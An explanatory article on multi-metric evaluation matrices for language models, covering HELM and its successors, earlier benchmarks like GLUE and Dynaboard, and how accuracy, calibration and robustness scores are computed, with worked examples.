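# Multi-metric evaluation matrices for language models

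## What is an evaluation matrix, and what problem was it meant to solve?

An evaluation matrix is a table of test scores for a language model. One side lists tasks, such as answering exam questions or summarising news, and the other lists qualities, such as how often the model is right, how well it handles typing errors and how fast it works. The best-known example is Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), which Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models released in November 2022. The original benchmark, HELM Classic, compared 30 models on 16 core tasks and 7 kinds of quality. Under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have kept the code and results online since June 2026 but add no new evaluations to the leaderboards.

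A language model takes in a piece of text, the prompt, and generates more text, the completion. It does so by assigning probabilities to possible continuations, and some interfaces give users the logarithms of these probabilities, called log probabilities. Depending on the prompt, the same model can answer a trivia question, condense an article or label a film review as positive or negative. This generality makes it hard to test.

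The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "benchmark" to mean a standardised test of how AI systems perform on specific tasks. A benchmark usually has a fixed set of questions, an answer key, a scoring rule and a public leaderboard on which developers compete.

### From one exam question to a row of scores

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) splits every test into a scenario, an adaptation and a metric. Its running example is a multiple-choice question about anatomy.

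A scenario is a testable version of some use of a language model. It has a task, a domain (what kind of text, who wrote it and when) and a language. In code, it is a list of items, each with an input and some reference answers, plus labels that mark the correct ones. For example, one anatomy item comes from MMLU, a collection of tests on 57 subjects. Its input is a question about which term describes the body's ability to maintain its normal state. The reference answers are anabolism, catabolism, tolerance and homeostasis, with homeostasis labeled as correct.

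Adaptation is the procedure that turns a general model into a system that answers a scenario's items. Testers can fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of the task, but Liang and colleagues only prompted it. Their anatomy prompt begins with a line introducing multiple-choice questions and answers about anatomy. Worked examples follow, normally five, each with lettered options and the correct letter. The prompt then gives the homeostasis question with its options A to D and ends with "Answer:". The settings limit the model's output to one token, which is a word or part of a word, and set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. The model gets the question right if its most probable continuation is D.

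A metric is a number that expresses how well the model does on one quality. A tester learns very little from one question, so the team runs all the anatomy items and computes several metrics from the results. In the paper's illustrative list, the model has an exact-match score of 0.571, meaning that it picks the correct letter 57.1% of the time. Its calibration error is 0.221, meaning that its confidence and its actual accuracy differ by about 22 percentage points on average. Two more scores measure accuracy after perturbations, which are small, controlled changes to the test items. The robustness score, which covers changes such as typos, is 0.551. The score for changes such as a switch of dialect, which counts towards fairness, is 0.524. The last metric is a running time of 0.147, presumably in seconds.

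Each of those numbers fills a cell, the place in the grid for one model's score on one pairing of scenario and metric. More scenarios add more rows. Here is a small invented matrix for two models:

| Scenario | Model A: accuracy | Model A: calibration error | Model A: accuracy with typos | Model B: accuracy | Model B: calibration error | Model B: accuracy with typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
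| Exam questions | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| Film-review sentiment | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.91 |
| Questions about a story | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.61 |

Higher is better for accuracy, lower for calibration error. Model A has higher plain accuracy on every task, by 3 to 6 points. In the story row, however, typos lower Model A's accuracy by 28 points and Model B's by only 5. On exam questions, Model A is right more often, but its confidence is a poor guide to which answers are right. This matters to anyone who plans to act only on the answers the model is sure of. On film reviews, Model A is ahead on all three metrics. Average accuracy (0.82 for Model A, 0.77 for Model B) would not show these differences. Which model is better overall depends on the use, and a single ranking needs a rule for combining the cells.

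### Benchmarks before HELM

Early benchmarks in language processing gave a model one number for one task. Once models could handle several tasks, researchers started to bundle datasets together. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) collected nine English datasets, with tasks ranging from judging whether a sentence is grammatical to judging whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the tasks used accuracy. Two paraphrase datasets with classes of uneven size added F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms, and two other tasks used correlation coefficients. Where a task had two metrics, the benchmark's site averaged them, then averaged the nine task scores to rank models on its leaderboard. All of these metrics measured whether the model was right. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes how GLUE nonetheless became a general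 marker of progress for the field.

GLUE did not stay useful for long. By July 2019, little more than a year after its release, the best model scored 88.4, above the estimated 87.1 for non-expert humans. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) responded with eight harder tasks in *SuperGLUE*. They still weighted all tasks equally in the average because they had no fair criterion for choosing other weights.

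SuperGLUE also included Winogender, a diagnostic test for gender bias that did not count toward the average score. It uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun, and the gender parity score is the percentage of pairs on which the model's answer stays the same. The baseline results show why this score should be read alongside accuracy. A program that always gave the most frequent answer got a perfect parity score of 100, with 50% accuracy. BERT, then among the leading models, got 97.8 with 51.7% accuracy. Both were about as accurate as guessing, so neither score was evidence of fairness.

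The collections kept growing. GPT-3's developers tested it on 42 datasets in 2020, and BIG-bench gathered an even larger set of tasks in 2022. Liang and colleagues describe these collections as lists of datasets with one main metric each, usually accuracy, so in the grid above they would have many more rows but still one column.

Criticism of single-metric leaderboards predates HELM. In *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) borrowed the microeconomic idea of utility, the benefit a consumer gets from a good. A leaderboard rewards only rank, but a person using a model benefits from any gain in accuracy, and also from small size, speed, robustness and equal treatment of different groups. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky imagined a task on which a simple word-sequence model reaches 78% accuracy, an older kind of neural network 81% and the leader 92%. A lightweight model at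 85% might suit many users, but few people have a reason to build one because it would not take first place. They argued that no single ranking could satisfy everyone, because users want different things. They wanted leaderboards to require figures such as model size, energy efficiency and response time, so that each user could re-rank the models by their own priorities.

Ethayarajh then helped build such a leaderboard with a team mostly at Facebook AI. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) had developers upload the model itself instead of their own scores, and ran every model under the same hardware constraints. For each of four tasks, it reported performance, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness. The fairness test changed pronouns, or swapped a name like "James" for "Jamal", and checked whether the prediction changed. The robustness test did the same with typos and paraphrases.

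Those five figures come in different units, so the team needed exchange rates. They put the models in order of performance and measured how much a quality M changed, on average, per point of performance between one model and the next. They called this the average marginal rate of substitution (AMRS). If it came to half a gigabyte of saved memory per point of accuracy, then each gigabyte saved would count as two points. The combined Dynascore is a weighted sum of the converted values:

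$$\text{Dynascore} = \sum_{M} w_M \cdot \frac{M}{\text{AMRS}(M, \text{performance})}$$

By default, performance carried half the weight and the other four qualities shared the rest equally. Users could change the ranking by adjusting the weights. On sentiment analysis, for example, giving more weight to speed and memory moved FastText, a small model of an older type, above T5, which uses a lot of memory.

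The default sentiment ranking has an odd result similar to the one for Winogender. FastText finished just below a baseline that gave every review the same label, even though FastText scored 53.3 for performance and the baseline scored 35.9. The baseline had a perfect 100 for both fairness and robustness because changing a name or spelling can't affect an answer that ignores the input. This is easy to see when the scores are listed side by side, but not when they are added together.

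Dynaboard was already an evaluation matrix in most respects, but for their published comparison Ma and colleagues fine-tuned the models for each task, so the scores are for specialised systems. By 2022 people were using one general model for many tasks and prompting it for each one, and there was no common matrix for evaluating models used this way.

### What HELM's designers wanted to fix

Liang and colleagues objected that researchers testing general models did not always measure qualities other than accuracy and, when they did, tended to use a separate dataset for each. For instance, a researcher might test for abusive text with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings from the web. That test does not directly measure abuse in the summaries or answers to questions that users would see. Separate datasets also conceal trade-offs, such as a gain in accuracy that comes with a loss of fairness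 on the same task. The imbalance between accuracy and other qualities has continued since HELM was active. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that almost all leading developers report capability benchmarks, while their reporting on responsible-AI benchmarks remains sparse.

They also complained that developers rarely tested their models on the same datasets. The team went through the published evaluations of more than 40 models and found 405 datasets, some used far more often than others. Google's T5 and a 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic shared no datasets in their original papers. The team could find no public results for several commercial models. On average, a model had results for 17.9% of HELM's core scenarios, or about three of the 16. The Stanford team's own runs raised that average to 96.0%. The other 4% is missing because five models could not supply the probabilities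 that some scenarios require and the interface to AI21 Labs' models returned errors.

The 17.9% depends on which scenarios the Stanford team picked. Several of them had no earlier results for any of the models, so another selection would have given a different starting point. In other ways the count was generous, since it included results that later researchers had added and results obtained under any conditions. On HellaSwag, a popular test of common sense, the published accuracy for T5 came from a fine-tuned version and the one for GPT-3 came from prompting, and both counted as coverage. Even two prompted results may not be comparable, since changing the details of the prompt can move the same model's score on the same scenario from about 30% to 80%. The T5 and Anthropic case is probably better evidence, because it does not depend on which 16 scenarios anyone chose. Neither developer is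 at fault in that case, since T5 appeared before prompting with worked examples became common.

One of HELM's three design principles is to combine broad coverage with an open statement of what is missing. The designers first listed the tasks and qualities they would ideally test, then chose a subset, so readers can see what was left out. In the launch announcement, *Language Models are Changing AI*, Bommasani, Liang and Lee named some of the gaps: languages other than English, newer uses such as copywriting, and any measure of how people and models work together.

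Measuring many metrics per scenario directly addresses the problem of scattered datasets. If people will use a model to summarise news, its accuracy, toxicity and speed should all be measured on that task, as long as each metric applies to it.

Standard conditions mean that all models face the same scenarios with the same prompts and, where the prompt includes worked examples, the same number of them. This puts some models at a disadvantage. T0++, a descendant of T5, was designed to work from instructions without examples, and T5 was never built to follow instructions in a prompt, yet HELM tested both with five examples. Liang and colleagues concede that some models would do better in other circumstances, and a developer could fairly object to a low score for that reason. But if every developer chose its own prompt, the results would be as hard to compare as they were before. Liang and colleagues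 suggested that developers declare how others should test their models and which uses they recommend them for.

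## How are the rows and columns of a matrix chosen?

HELM's designers first listed what they wanted the matrix to cover. For the rows, they listed tasks that researchers in language processing study, and for the columns, qualities of interest at AI conferences.

### From conference tracks to 16 rows

Liang and colleagues found it difficult to work out from first principles everything people might do with a language model, so they borrowed an existing list. It came from the 2022 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a major conference in the field, which sorted its papers into tracks such as summarisation, machine translation and syntax. The team used some judgment to list the usual tasks for each track, then cut the list twice.

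The team first removed tasks that make little sense for a model of English text, such as translation and image captioning. It then removed tasks that users rarely meet directly, such as parsing (working out the grammatical structure of a sentence) and judging whether one sentence follows from another. It left dialogue to a separate study. Five tasks remained: question answering, information retrieval (ranking passages by how well they answer a query), summarisation, sentiment analysis and toxicity detection (spotting abusive comments). The team added a sixth, miscellaneous text classification, to represent the many small sorting jobs that organisations have, such as working out what a bank customer is asking about.

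A conference programme shows what researchers study, which may not be what people use models for. Liang and colleagues noticed this problem when they found that the conference tracks looked quite different from OpenAI's published examples of uses for its models. They also pointed out that some uses can't be listed in advance, because people will think of them only once the technology exists.

The team could not list every domain (the what, who and when of a text), so they looked for variety when picking datasets. For question answering, they took one dataset built from Google searches, one about books and film scripts, and one made of conversations. They tried to cover tasks, domains and languages separately, because covering every combination would have cost too much. As a result, the matrix can miss combinations that matter, such as toxicity detection in text by marginalised groups. For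 some domains, such as text by elderly people, few or no datasets existed.

In a few cases the columns influenced the choice of rows. IMDB, a set of film reviews, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, came with contrast sets, which are items altered so that the correct answer changes. These allow an extra test of robustness. CivilComments, a set of comments from news sites, has labels for the demographic groups each comment mentions, so testers can compare a model's accuracy across groups.

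The final selection has nine scenarios for question answering, two each for information retrieval and summarisation, and one for each of the other three tasks. Question answering therefore makes up more than half of the rows and will dominate any unweighted average over scenarios.

### From 32 qualities to seven columns

For the columns, the team went through the calls for papers of AI conferences and noted every quality that each research community studies. The combined list has 32 entries, from accuracy to morality. They kept a quality only if a tester could measure it with black-box access, which means sending prompts and reading the output and its log probabilities without looking inside the model. The tester also had to be able to measure it without knowing how the developer built the model or where people would use it. Seven qualities passed: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness,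 bias, toxicity and the efficiency of running the model. The other 25 failed for the following reasons:

| What a tester would need | Qualities that failed |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of how the developer built the model | privacy, environmental impact, training efficiency, memory efficiency, sample efficiency, causality, linguistic plausibility, participatory design, theoretical guarantees |
| A model with a particular structure | explainability, provenance |
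| Access to the inside of the model | interpretability |
| Knowledge of the system around the model | security, reliability, maintainability, transparency |
| Knowledge of the social setting | accessibility, accountability, creativity, emotional intelligence, legality, morality, oversight, trustworthiness, user experience |

The team then added two of these, training efficiency and environmental impact, back as part of the efficiency column. They could do this because some developers had published figures on the energy and emissions of training.

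One objection is that this filter keeps qualities that are easy to measure, whether or not they are important. The team's list partly supports this objection. It sorts the conferences into nine groups, and privacy appears in eight of them, as often as accuracy does. Interpretability appears in six groups and security in four. Toxicity and calibration appear in only two each, yet they have columns and privacy, interpretability and security do not. The number of conferences that mention a quality is at best a rough guide to its importance, but these counts show that the filter influenced the choice of columns far more than researchers' interests did.

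Liang and colleagues acknowledge that what HELM measures mostly reflects what their information and access made feasible. They defend their choices by noting that the published list gives a reason for each omission. The qualities they would add first are user experience, linguistic plausibility (how far a model's language abilities resemble a person's) and provenance (whether a reader can trace a claim to its source). For scenarios, their priorities are medical, financial and educational text, customer service, and text by non-native speakers of English. They call it an oversight that they left out data-to-text generation, which turns structured data into prose. They also had no tests of planning, or of the use of models for spam and fraud.

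This is a good answer to anyone who suspects the designers of hiding something, but it is less help to people who look only at the leaderboard, because they can't see that a column is missing. The filter also depends on what developers allow at the time. Calibration passed in 2022 because testers could get log probabilities, which many newer commercial interfaces do not provide. The list itself came from academics, and the team suggested that polling larger and more diverse groups might improve it.

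### Why 98 of the 112 cells have scores

Sixteen scenarios and seven metrics make 112 possible pairs. Liang and colleagues measured 98 of them, or 87.5%. The 14 blanks fall in two places:

| Scenarios | Number | Metrics missing from each | Blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, multiple choice | 4 | bias, toxicity | 8 |
| Question answering, other formats | 5 | none | 0 |
| Information retrieval | 2 | none | 0 |
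| Summarisation | 2 | calibration, robustness, fairness | 6 |
| Sentiment analysis, toxicity detection, miscellaneous classification | 3 | none | 0 |
| Total | 16 | | 14 |

In the four multiple-choice scenarios (HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, TruthfulQA and MMLU), the model only picks from the answers that the test supplies, so it writes no text of its own to check for bias or toxicity.

The team deliberately left six summarisation cells blank. Robustness and fairness scores depend on perturbing the input, and with a long piece of writing it is hard to say how the reference answer should change in response, so the team did not trust the resulting scores. Calibration is similarly difficult to measure because a summary is seldom simply right or wrong.

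Some of the 98 filled cells provide little information. In six scenarios, including film reviews and passage ranking, the expected output is a yes, a no or a label from a fixed list. HELM still counts bias and toxicity as measured in these scenarios, which fills 12 cells, but a model that answers "positive" or "negative" has little chance to be abusive. Most of the 14 robustness scores are also narrow. Only BoolQ and IMDB test whether the model changes its answer when the meaning of the input changes. The other 12 scenarios test only whether it copes with harmless changes such as misspellings.

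### Core and targeted scenarios

The 16 scenarios in this count are called "core" only because the team measured the full range of metrics on them as far as possible. Liang and colleagues say these scenarios are no more fundamental than the others. HELM Classic also has 26 targeted scenarios, for a total of 42. The targeted scenarios belong to seven evaluations, each of which isolates one skill or risk: language understanding, knowledge, reasoning, copying of copyrighted text, disinformation, bias, and toxicity.

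The core scenarios resemble real uses, but this makes a bad score hard to explain. A model that gives a wrong answer about a story may have misread a sentence, lacked a fact or drawn a faulty conclusion. Targeted scenarios are meant to separate these causes. BLiMP, for example, tests grammar with pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is acceptable English. The model passes if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability. The team also built a dataset of short prompts, such as "The capital of France is", to test knowledge with as little reading or reasoning as possible. The prompts cover 86 types of fact in 12 subject areas.

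Targeted scenarios also fill some gaps in the rows. The core set has no scenario devoted to a particular variety of English, so the team added tweets by African American and white users, and text from ten countries including India, Jamaica and Kenya. These datasets have no questions and answers attached, so the team could measure only how well a model predicts the text, not how well it would serve the people who write that way. Liang and colleagues say they would have preferred to test these varieties in real uses.

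### The same scenarios for every quality, or a dataset for each?

HELM Classic thus contains two designs. The core measures every metric on the same scenarios, while the targeted part mostly uses separate datasets for each skill or risk. Stanford researchers and their partners later built similar benchmarks for other kinds of model, and these benchmarks mix the two designs in different proportions.

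The first was HEIM, for models that turn text into pictures. In *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) chose 12 qualities and gave a reason for each. Earlier benchmarks covered how well a picture matches its description and how realistic it looks. The team added aesthetics and originality because people were using these models to make art, and originality also bears on copyright. They took toxicity, bias, fairness, robustness and efficiency from HELM, along with its focus on societal impact. They call each quality an "aspect" and define it as a scenario paired with a metric, so an aspect is no longer purely a column. Knowledge and reasoning, which HELM Classic tests with targeted scenarios, are aspects in HEIM, just as fairness is.

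HEIM crosses rows and columns where it can. It took captions of everyday photographs from the MS-COCO dataset and altered them, adding typos to test robustness, changing gender or dialect to test fairness, and translating them to test multilinguality. People then rated how well each generated picture matched its caption. DALL-E 2, an OpenAI model from 2022, scored 4.44 out of 5 on the original captions. Its score fell by 0.16 with Spanish captions, 0.54 with Chinese and 2.64 with Hindi. Since the captions describe the same scenes, the language is the most likely cause of the drop. The main advantage of the crossed design is that it changes one thing at a time and compares the results.

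For toxicity, however, Lee and colleagues used a separate collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. Several models made such images in more than 10% of cases, even though the prompts were not toxic, while others did so in less than 1%. Captions of ordinary photographs would probably not have separated the models this clearly. Similarly, models in HELM Classic rarely wrote anything toxic in the core scenarios, but they did so much more often when given toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts. A developer needs both a crossed design, which estimates how often a harm occurs in ordinary use, and a dedicated dataset, which can show what a model does when provoked.

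*VHELM* (2024) extends the approach to models that read text and images together, but relies much more on separate datasets for different aspects. It maps 21 existing datasets to nine aspects, with one dataset each for bias, toxicity and safety. A-OKVQA, a set of questions about photographs, is still used for several aspects. The original questions test knowledge, a version in African American English tests fairness, translations test multilinguality, and a version with typos tests robustness.

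The multilinguality column shows how the two designs can give different results. It includes the translated A-OKVQA questions and EXAMS-V, a set of school exam questions in 11 languages. The models did not always rank in the same order on the two, and *VHELM* suggests this is because EXAMS-V also requires knowledge and reasoning. A low score on EXAMS-V could mean that a model reads Hungarian badly or that it is weak at physics. For the translated questions, a tester can subtract a model's score from its score on the English originals.

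When columns use separate datasets, the choice of dataset can also change what a column measures. In HELM Classic, the toxicity column measures how often the model's own output is abusive, and detecting abuse in other people's comments is a task with its own row. In VHELM, the toxicity score is accuracy at recognising hateful memes. A model could be good at recognising hateful memes and still write hateful text, so the two toxicity scores are not comparable.

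A matrix of this kind is also much easier to fill. In *VHELM*'s table of models against aspects, every box has a tick, whereas earlier evaluations had left most boxes empty, but one dataset is enough for a tick. HELM Classic's 87.5% counts scenarios against metrics, which is a harder standard, even with the thin cells described above. *VHELM* acknowledges that its coverage of toxicity and safety is thin and that its aspects overlap. For example, it counts a switch to African American English as fairness, but this could equally count as robustness.

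*AHELM* (2025) covers models that take audio input. It has ten aspects, including emotion detection, and matches each aspect with the datasets that mainly test it. The team found 14 suitable datasets and built two more where they saw gaps. One of the new datasets, PARADE, tests for stereotypes. A male or female voice says a line such as "Where is your pain?", and the model has to say whether the speaker is more likely to be a doctor or a nurse. The right answer is "unclear", because the words fit both jobs equally well.

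*AHELM* includes a check on whether a dataset tests the quality it is meant to represent. It adds three simple systems in which speech-recognition software writes a transcript and GPT-4o, a language model, answers from the transcript alone, with no access to tone of voice. These systems scored highest on MELD, a test of emotion detection with clips from the sitcom *Friends*. The words evidently revealed most of the emotions, so a high score on MELD is weak evidence that a model can detect emotion from tone of voice. On MUStARD, which tests for sarcasm, the same systems ranked in the lower half, as one would expect if tone matters. Any benchmark that relies on one or two datasets per quality needs a check like this, because a single poor dataset can make a whole column misleading.

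### Rows chosen with clinicians

The benchmarks above took their tasks from researchers or existing datasets. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) were unhappy with medical benchmarks because about 64% of evaluations in health care looked only at licensing exams and diagnosis, and only 5% used real patient records. Hospitals also need people to write notes, answer patients' messages and assign billing codes, so the team asked people who do this work which tasks to include in *MedHELM*.

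The team began with tasks from a review in the medical journal *JAMA*. With one clinician, they organized these into 98 tasks, 21 subcategories and five categories: decision support, clinical notes, communication with patients, research, and administration. They then surveyed 29 clinicians from 14 specialties, who put 96.7% of the subcategories into the categories the team had intended and rated the list's coverage of routine medical work at 4.21 out of 5. The clinicians' 107 comments led the team to expand the list to 121 tasks in 22 subcategories.

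Bedi and colleagues treat the 96.7% as evidence that the list matches how clinicians think about their work, but it is not very strong evidence because almost anyone would put "Conducting Literature Research" under "Medical Research Assistance". The coverage rating and the comments are more informative because they could and did reveal missing tasks.

The team then assembled 35 benchmarks to test the tasks on the list. Of these, 17 already existed, five were adapted from existing medical datasets and 13 were new. They cover all 22 subcategories, but 15 subcategories have only one benchmark each, and 35 benchmarks are too few to represent 121 tasks in any depth. The range of metrics is much narrower than in HELM Classic. Each benchmark has one main score for the quality of the answers, and the team also estimated what each model cost to run.

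Even so, models scored lower on the new rows than on a popular set of medical exam questions, MedQA, where language models had reached about 99%. On MedHELM, the nine models in the 2025 comparison averaged between 0.76 and 0.89, on a scale from 0 to 1, for communication with patients, but only 0.53 to 0.63 for administration. Some of this difference may come from the scoring. A panel of three language models graded free-text answers for accuracy, completeness and clarity, while tasks such as billing codes required the model to match a fixed answer. The two kinds of score are not directly comparable, so the models may be better at administration, relative to their other work, than the averages suggest.

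## How are accuracy, calibration and robustness measured?

HELM Classic's accuracy column holds six different measures, because being right takes a different form in each kind of task. Liang and colleagues use "accuracy" as an umbrella term for whichever measure is standard for a scenario:

| Measure | What earns credit | Core scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The output is identical to the correct reference | HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, TruthfulQA, MMLU |
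| Quasi-exact match | The output is identical once capitals, punctuation, articles and extra spaces are ignored | BoolQ, IMDB, CivilComments, RAFT (miscellaneous classification) |
| F1 | The output shares words with the reference | NaturalQuestions (Google searches, two versions), NarrativeQA (books and film scripts), QuAC (conversations) |
| Reciprocal rank | The first relevant passage comes near the top | MS MARCO (regular) |
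| NDCG | All the relevant passages come in a good order | MS MARCO (TREC) |
| ROUGE-2 | The summary shares two-word sequences with the reference | CNN/DailyMail, XSUM |

For free-text answers, F1 combines precision (the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer). It is twice their product divided by their sum. Suppose the reference answer is "20 July 1969". The answer "1969" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, so its F1 is 0.5. The wrong answer "20 July 1968" has 2/3 for both, so its F1 is 0.67, which is higher than the score for the short correct answer.

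In information retrieval, the model ranks passages, and the score depends on where the relevant ones appear. The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage, so second place gives 0.5 and tenth place 0.1. If none of the top ten is relevant, the score is 0. NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) suits passages graded for relevance, for example from 0 to 3. It divides each grade by log2(position + 1), so passages further down the list count for less. It then adds up the results for the top ten and divides the sum by the total for the ideal order. If a model puts a grade-1 passage first and a grade-3 passage second, its total is 1 + 3/1.58, or 2.89. The ideal order would get 3.63, so the NDCG is 0.80.

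ROUGE-2 has much the same weakness as F1. For example, the reference summary "the council approved the new bridge" has five two-word sequences. The summary "the council rejected the new bridge" shares three of them, so it scores 0.6 although it means the opposite. "Councillors backed plans for a crossing" is correct but scores 0 because it shares none.

These differences make it hard to compare scores across rows. Guessing scores about 0.5 on a two-way choice such as film reviews and 0.25 on MMLU's four options, but close to 0 on F1 or ROUGE-2. A model that scores 0.6 on film reviews and 0.4 on NarrativeQA may well be better at NarrativeQA. Comparing models within a row is much safer because the measure is the same for all of them. Each score is an average over items, so a model can do well overall and still fail on a small group of items.

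### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If it labels 1,000 sentences as toxic with a probability of 0.7 each, about 700 of them should be toxic. HELM takes the probability that the model assigns to its chosen answer as its confidence, then computes the expected calibration error (ECE). To do this, the tester sorts the answers by confidence and divides them into bins. For each bin, the tester finds the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

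$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{n_i}{n}\,\left|\hat{p}_i - \hat{a}_i\right|$$

Here $m$ is the number of bins, $n_i$ is the number of answers in bin $i$, and $n$ is the total number of answers. The average confidence in bin $i$ is $\hat{p}_i$, and the share of correct answers is $\hat{a}_i$. HELM uses ten bins with the same number of answers in each.

Suppose a model gives five answers with a confidence of 0.9, of which four are right, and five with a confidence of 0.6, of which two are right. With one bin for each confidence level, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Each bin holds half of the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15.

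The vertical bars in the formula affect the result because they turn negative gaps into positive ones. Liang and colleagues include them in their general definition but omit them from the appendix formula for test data, probably by mistake. Suppose the model had got all five of its 0.9 answers right. It would then be underconfident by 0.1 in that bin and overconfident by 0.2 in the other. The ECE would still be 0.15, but without the bars the two gaps would partly cancel and give 0.05. Putting all ten answers in one bin would also give 0.05, because the average confidence is 0.75 and the share correct is 0.7. The choice of bins can therefore change the ECE by a factor of three for the same answers.

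A low ECE also doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. Suppose a model gave the same ten answers, six of them right, with a confidence of 0.6 for each. Its ECE would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

Selective classification tests for this kind of usefulness. The model answers only the questions on which it is most confident and leaves the rest, for example to a person. The share that it answers is the coverage. In the original example, accuracy is 0.8 at 50% coverage and 0.6 at full coverage, so the confidence does help to pick out the better answers. Here are three invented models that give the same ten answers with different confidence:

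| Confidence on the two halves | ECE | Accuracy on the confident half | Accuracy on all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.99 and 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0 | no confident half to pick | 0.6 |

The model with 0.99 and 0.95 is badly overconfident, but its selective accuracy is as good as that of the model with 0.9 and 0.6, because selective classification depends only on the order of the answers, which is the same for both. Either model could be used to send the doubtful half to a human reviewer, but the overconfident one would mislead someone who needs to know the actual risk of an error.

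HELM reports accuracy on the 10% of answers with the highest confidence, and average accuracy over all levels of coverage. It tests at most 1,000 items per scenario, so the 10% figure is computed from at most 100 answers per run.

Tests of real models also show that calibration differs from the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They measured this ability with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The correlation between AUROC and expected calibration error (ECE) was generally low, and in some cases close to zero, so a matrix that includes only one of them leaves out information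 that users may need.

### Calibration when log probabilities are hidden

Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023), a slimmed-down successor to HELM Classic, dropped the calibration column because so many newer interfaces do not provide log probabilities. *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* reports that most of OpenAI's GPT-5 and o-series models do not provide them. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 do so only with reasoning switched off, so a tester who relied on log probabilities would be measuring a different mode from the one many people use.

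Testers now have several substitutes. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares all four of the following signals:

| Signal | How the tester gets a number | Needs log probabilities | Runs of the model per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Read off the probability of the chosen answer | yes | 1 |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a percentage along with its answer | no | 1 |
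| Hedging words | Convert phrases such as "probably" into a number | no | 1 |
| Agreement | Ask the same question several times and count how often the most common answer comes up | no | as many as there are samples |

Stated confidence is the substitute that requires the least extra computation, because it adds only a few words to an answer the model is already giving. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that the result depends on the wording of the request and the format of the reply.

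*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very difficult questions, uses this method. It asks each model for a confidence from 0% to 100% and reports a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of proofs in theoretical computer science, uses the same formula:

$$\text{RMS calibration error} = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|B_k|}{N}\left(\text{acc}(B_k)-\text{conf}(B_k)\right)^2}$$

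Here $|B_k|$ is the number of answers in bin $k$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the result is never below the ECE for the same bins. In the two-bin example, it is 0.158, while the ECE is 0.15.

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini had an accuracy of 13.4% on Humanity's Last Exam and a calibration error of 0.80. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports much lower calibration errors for newer models on the original questions, 0.45 for GPT-5.2 and 0.40 for Claude Opus 4.6. Correcting faulty questions and answers reduced these to 0.36 and 0.32. About a fifth of the two models' apparent miscalibration therefore came from faults in the test, because a model that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

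Higher accuracy also explains some of the improvement in calibration error since 2025. A model that always states 95% confidence has a calibration error of 0.82 when it gets 13% of the questions right and 0.48 when it gets 47% right, even though it has not become any better at recognising its mistakes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) adds that calibration error does not measure hallucination, the production of plausible but false statements. A model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence would have a perfect calibration error of 0.

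A different measure avoids bins altogether. In July 2026, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models for stated confidence on 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that the model had no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The main score was the Brier score:

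$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

$p_i$ is the stated confidence, and $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and on average a forecaster gets the best score by reporting its true belief. Of the three invented models in the table above, the one with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 scores 0.225. The one whose confidence is always 0.6 scores slightly worse, at 0.24, even though its ECE is zero. The overconfident model scores 0.369.

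Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103 after rounding. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasise that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (82.7%), was not the best calibrated. This is weak evidence for a difference between accuracy and calibration, because the two models' Brier scores match to three decimal places.

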